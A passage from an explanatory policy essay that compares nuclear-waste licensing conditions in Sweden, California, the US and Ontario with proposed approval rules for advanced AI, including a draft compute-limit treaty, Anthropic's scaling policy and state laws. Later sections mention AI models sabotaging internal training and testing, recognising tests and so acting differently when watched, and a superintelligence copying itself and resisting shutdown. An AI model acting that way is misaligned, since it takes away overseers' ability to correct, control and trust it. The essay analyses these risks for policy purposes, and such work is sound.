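Two utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court agreed but upheld the California law, because states could still decide whether they needed a power plant and what it might cost. California had said that without a disposal route, spent fuel could pile up until reactors had to shut down, at unpredictable expense to customers. The Court accepted this economic purpose and did not look for hidden motives. It also said that a state ban based on safety concerns would fall within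 the field reserved for the federal government. If California's legislators had given the Flowers Report's moral argument as their reason, the Court would probably have struck down the law.

A company that wants to build a nuclear plant in California cannot meet the condition on its own. It can design a repository and pay for research, but it needs federal approval, which depends on politics in Washington and Nevada. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The United States still has no approved repository for spent fuel from power stations.

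California's restriction also applies early in a project. Under a companion section on reprocessing, officials may keep processing applications, but they cannot grant a certificate, and builders cannot start installing permanent structures, until the requirements are met (FindLaw, *California Code, Public Resources Code*, updated January 2025). Unlike Sweden, California therefore never had a finished reactor standing idle while the state decided about waste.

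California has not approved a new nuclear plant since 1976. The law may have had little to do with this, because American utilities ordered no reactors anywhere in the country for about thirty years after 1978. The exempt reactors could keep producing waste. In 2022 the legislature voted to let Diablo Canyon run until as late as 2030, without requiring a waste test.

### "Waste confidence" in the United States

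The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a looser test than California's, requiring a prediction about disposal rather than a demonstration. In 1977 it said it would not continue to license reactors unless it had reasonable confidence that the waste could and would be disposed of safely in due course.

There was little evidence to support confidence. According to CCNR's collection, the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's audit office, warned Congress in September 1977 that nuclear power could not remain a practical source of energy without a disposal programme. The collection also quotes a panel of earth scientists who told the Environmental Protection Agency that they were "surprised and dismayed" by how few data existed on most of the candidate rocks.

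In *Minnesota v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), opponents challenged permission for two plants to store more spent fuel on site. The federal appeals court in Washington left the permits in force but told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that storage or disposal elsewhere would be available by the time the plants' licences expired, between 2007 and 2009. If not, the NRC had to consider whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants.

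The NRC responded in 1984 with its first "waste confidence" decision, which found reasonable assurance that at least one repository would open by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it changed the date to the first quarter of the twenty-first century, and in 2010, with the Yucca Mountain project in doubt, it said that a repository would be available "when necessary". Each time the expected date became implausible, the NRC replaced it but still concluded that a repository would be available. The 2010 version was almost impossible to disprove, since any delay could mean that a repository was not yet necessary.

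In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the same court struck down the 2010 decision because the NRC had not examined the environmental effects of never opening a repository and had not properly assessed leaks and fires in the pools that hold spent fuel. In response, the NRC suspended final decisions on reactor licences for two years, the closest the federal test came to working as a condition.

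The 2014 rule on continued storage allowed the NRC to resume issuing licences. It relies on a single national environmental study, which covers storage for sixty years after a reactor's licence ends, for another hundred years, and indefinitely. The rule drops the prediction of when a repository will open, and the appeals court upheld it in 2016. This approach is more honest than "when necessary" because the study openly includes the possibility that the waste is never disposed of. But American environmental law only requires an agency to study the effects of its decisions, not to refuse a licence if those effects are bad. Waste confidence began as a possible reason for the NRC to stop licensing, but by 2014 the lack of a repository was just one of the scenarios in a study.

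### Ontario's review date

In 1978, Ontario's Porter Commission on electricity planning endorsed wording nearly identical to Britain's, with a 20,000-megawatt threshold and a 1985 review date. It also wanted an independent panel of experts to monitor disposal research and report to the national regulator.

Porter was less clear about what should follow from poor progress than about the date. In one passage, which CCNR reprints, he wrote that a moratorium on new stations "should be considered" in 1985, and in another that it "would be justified". The inquiry's final report, in 1980, moved the date to 1990 and made progress much harder to judge, because it now had to satisfy technical and social advisory committees, provincial and federal regulators, and the people of Ontario, particularly those who would live near a disposal site. Porter gave no rule for settling disagreements among them.

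A committee that examined the research programme found "no criteria for judging whether proposed solutions are acceptable" and no established procedure for approving or rejecting them. The first phase, due to end in 1980, had slipped to at least 1982, and researchers had drilled only two of the eight categories of rock body they planned to test. Without such criteria, an independent panel could have reported this delay but could not have judged whether the research had succeeded.

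Ontario never made the recommendation binding. The threshold would not have applied anyway, because the province's reactors totalled about 14,000 megawatts after it completed its last large station, Darlington, in 1993. Canada chose a repository site in north-western Ontario in November 2024. Six months later the province approved construction of a new small reactor at Darlington, although the repository is not due to open until the 2040s.

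### Which drafting choices mattered

| Case | Wording | Judge | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1977 | Show "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" can be effected | National government | None | Refusal in 1978, approval in 1979; repository construction from 2025 |
| California, 1976 | Federal approval of "a demonstrated technology or means" | State energy commission, with a veto for either house of the legislature | None | No new plants |
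| US regulator, 1984 to 2014 | Reasonable assurance that a repository will be available | NRC, reviewed by the courts | 2007–09, then 2025, then "when necessary" | Licensing continued, apart from a two-year pause |
| Ontario, 1978 | Close to the British wording, above 20,000 megawatts | Independent panel to monitor progress | 1985, then 1990 | Never binding |

Sweden had the strictest standard of proof in the table, but its condition was met on paper within about two years. Requiring absolute safety did not help much because the government judging the evidence could decide what "absolute" meant. The requirement also made an honest approval difficult. Nobody can show that a repository will be absolutely safe for hundreds of thousands of years, so any government that wanted to approve one had to stretch the words. The requirement to show "where" the waste would go was more useful because geologists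 could check it against drill cores, and it led to the only outright refusal under the Swedish law. It would have been stronger still if the Act had required the owner to name its intended site and had made the geologists' finding binding.

Sweden's condition was harder to enforce than California's because it came later in the process. The Act applied when an owner wanted to load fuel, so the government had to decide while expensive reactors stood ready to run. California's legislators applied their condition before construction, when refusal costs far less.

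California's condition became a lasting ban mainly because the applicant could not satisfy it. Swedish utilities could commission the studies themselves, which gave them a reason to spend money on disposal. A Californian utility has much less reason to do so because the decision belongs to a federal government that may not act for decades. A condition like California's lets legislators impose a permanent ban without admitting it. If they want the waste problem solved, they need to give the applicant a way to solve it, or at least a fallback in case the outside body never decides.

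The deadlines achieved very little. Porter's inquiry postponed its own date within two years, and the NRC revised its prediction twice. The body that set each date was free to change it, and no licence lapsed when it did. The American pause of 2012 happened because a court with no role in licensing reactors threw out the prediction.

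## Writing a similar condition for advanced AI

Nobody appears to have applied the Flowers Report itself to AI. The nearest attempt is *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a draft that applies "best practices" from nuclear safety policy to AI. Its author no longer agrees with all of it. But several groups have proposed conditional approval for AI, and one used wording very close to the Commission's.

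The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, lifted only after "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it. The Statement also requires "strong public buy-in". The Commission had likewise asked for proof of a disposal method and wide public understanding before a large nuclear programme.

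Signatories interpret the Statement differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In his interpretation, developers could satisfy the condition. The actor Stephen Fry, who sees "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence, seems to hope they never will.

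### What to withhold, and at what point

A government could withhold permission to train a model, to release it, or to go beyond a certain scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction, would restrict training by scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Secret training would therefore be slow, because 16 such chips running at full capacity would take about two years to reach the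 upper limit.

Because the treaty sets a numerical limit, nobody has to argue about what counts as "large", as British ministers could. But the amount of computation is a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods and lets officials change the limits quickly. The upper limit is also low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as it allows.

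Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base the limit on a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still uses abilities as its trigger. Its voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic revised this definition in both April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had admitted on the policy's web page that showing a model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than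 we would like".

The difficulty became obvious in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads its competitors applies only if it has such a model or "will imminently develop" one, so whether the promise applies now depends largely on what "imminently" means.

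A condition on release is easier to enforce but comes late. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally. Anthropic says in its own policy that, in the near term, a model is most likely to do lasting damage by sabotage when used internally, because it could interfere with how the company trains and tests the next one. A condition that applies only at release has the same weakness as Sweden's law, which applied once the reactors were built.

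### What developers must show

The Statement asks for safe and controllable development but does not describe what evidence would establish it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the world might lift the ban once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. But they leave the exact conditions "open to debate". The treaty has no end date, and permanently relaxing it requires the consent of both the United States and China.

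Another approach is to make each developer prove safety in advance with a safety case. Anthropic recommends something like this for the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a "strong argument" that neither outsiders nor its own staff could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic used to list required controls for future models, but now considers such lists "overly rigid".

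Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates such an argument. One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and direct tests. Two of the four conclude only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely". This resembles the Swedish repository design, in which several imperfect barriers together were supposed to make the waste safe. The reasoning works if the barriers fail independently. But Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the supporting claims at once.

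The standard of proof is vague in all of these. "Very unlikely" has no number attached, and Anthropic decides whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. "Broad scientific consensus" measures agreement among experts, who can all be wrong, or stay divided even when the evidence is good. "Beyond reasonable doubt" at least requires whoever applies it to judge the evidence itself.

### Who decides

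At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company may publish criticism but cannot stop a model. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. The Flowers Commission worried similarly about leaving waste to the organisations that produced it.

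Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, says the company first promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic published its reasons and a record of the changes, but it decided for itself to loosen its own commitment.

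The MIRI treaty goes to the other extreme by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and letting either refuse permission for a monitored run. A developer with an excellent safety case could be refused permission because of an unrelated quarrel between the two governments. A Californian utility similarly depends on decisions in Washington.

### What may continue, and who must consent

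The treaty leaves existing models in use and allows exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The Statement prohibits only superintelligence, which Hardin defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This ban is much narrower, but a developer could approach the line one model at a time and dispute where it lies. MIRI tries to prevent this by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

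Of these proposals, only the Statement makes public support a condition, and it gives no way to measure that support. In the Institute's American poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. In response to another question, 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing superintelligence. A government that wants to make public consent a condition should decide in advance what the question will be and who will ask it.

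### What the law requires now

Three American states have passed laws for the largest AI developers that mainly require disclosure and audits. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, summarises them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

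None of these duties requires proof that a model is safe before its release. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the Californian and New York laws. A duty to publish such a policy does not require the company to include a promise to stop.

The federal government asks for less. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

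The British government has stated a principle for AI but has not set a condition. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use, which Britain would pursue through its 2027 G20 presidency. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. An independent check could become the basis of an approval rule, but only if developers that failed it had to stop.

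### The Statement redrafted as a law

An enforceable version of the Statement might read as follows.

1. Nobody may train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations without a licence. Existing models may stay in use.
2. A developer must apply separately to train a model, to use it internally and to release it, and must publish a safety case each time.
3. The safety case must show beyond reasonable doubt that people will be able to correct the model and shut it down, and that it will not cause a catastrophe.
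4. Twelve scientists with no financial interest in any AI developer judge the safety case. Ten must agree before the government may grant a licence.
5. If the panel refuses, it must list the evidence that is missing.
6. The legislature must approve the first licence at each stage by a vote, at least six months after the panel publishes its findings.

This draft specifies who decides, what triggers the decision and how an applicant can win approval, all of which the Statement leaves out. It also applies before training, when the least would be lost by a refusal. But it replaces "superintelligence" with a number, so it covers many models that nobody would call superintelligent. A higher number would exempt them but might also exempt a dangerous model, and nobody knows what the right number is.

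Several other terms are undefined. Anthropic's policy describes catastrophic risks as including "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could cover anything from a war to a financial crash. "Able to shut it down" might refer to a laboratory test or to thousands of copies running in other countries. The ten votes settle disagreements about reasonable doubt but do not define which doubts are reasonable. Whoever appoints the panel could also choose scientists whose views are already known. A legislative vote is easy to count but is not quite the same as "strong public buy-in".

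The first licence is the hardest to write a condition for, because the safety case must describe a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to base its case on smaller models and its training methods, and the panel would have to decide how far that evidence applies to the new model. Separate licences for internal use and release let the panel reassess the case once there is a model to test.

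### How AI differs from nuclear waste

Nuclear and AI developers have both pressed ahead while expecting to solve the safety problem later. In 1976 the British nuclear industry planned a huge expansion before it had properly studied waste disposal. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as hoping that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Both industries have also grown in steps, each small enough to look like a continuation of the last.

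High-level waste is a very different hazard from advanced AI. It is dangerous but passive, its composition is known, its radioactivity falls over time, and it can sit in a guarded store for decades. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, even a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three. If that is right, there may be no equivalent of interim storage for a superintelligence once it is running. An untrained model needs no storage, which is another reason to apply the condition before training.

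A proof of safety for AI would also go out of date much faster than one for nuclear waste. Once geologists have characterised a body of rock, their findings should hold for a long time. An AI safety case applies to particular models and safeguards, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. AI also poses several separate problems. A developer could solve alignment and still have its model stolen, or sell it to someone who uses it to make weapons. The Commission could ask for "a method", but an AI condition needs a list of requirements that will change over time.

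The British nuclear industry was also largely state-owned, so ministers could delay a reactor without worrying that a competitor would build it first, and a reactor in France did not add to Britain's waste. If one AI company waits, however, its rivals can still create the danger it is trying to avoid.

### Three objections

Waiting could delay very large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Supporters of the Statement reply that specialised tools can supply much of the benefit without superintelligence. That may be true of reading scans, but nobody has shown that it is true of scientific research in general, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some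 beneficial abilities. They mainly argue that the risk is large enough to justify this. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. A delay of some years is worth a great deal of lost medicine if the chance is anywhere near that high, but is hard to defend if the chance is tiny.

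The second objection concerns foreign competition, and it is stronger than any the nuclear industry could raise in 1976. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They would therefore bind both countries, track the specialised chips that training requires, and permit military strikes on illegal AI facilities as a last resort. This answers the objection in principle, but the two countries show no sign of cooperating that closely. A 2026 headline in The Star reads *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, although Amodei notes that the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

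Anthropic makes its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay while it produces a strong safety argument. If every rival with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. But it promises no delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. Amodei now also wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These would slow every company they covered without requiring any of them to prove safety first, much like the slow pace of reactor orders that Flowers was willing to accept.

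Finally, critics can object that nobody will ever prove an AI system safe. Amodei writes that developers can make the risks very small but can never reduce them to "precisely zero". As in 1976, part of the reply is that "beyond reasonable doubt" is a lower standard than certainty. But the objection is stronger for AI. Engineers can calculate how fast water dissolves glass, while Scher and colleagues say that no one can be certain how an AI would act in situations unlike its training. If that does not change, an honest panel would refuse every application, and the condition would become a ban like California's. MIRI would accept this result, since its researchers expect a halt might have to last for decades. A legislature that wants a condition rather than a ban would have to say beforehand what evidence would be enough. But Anthropic, which has spent three years trying to write such rules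 for itself, says it still cannot specify in advance which tests and safeguards future models will need.
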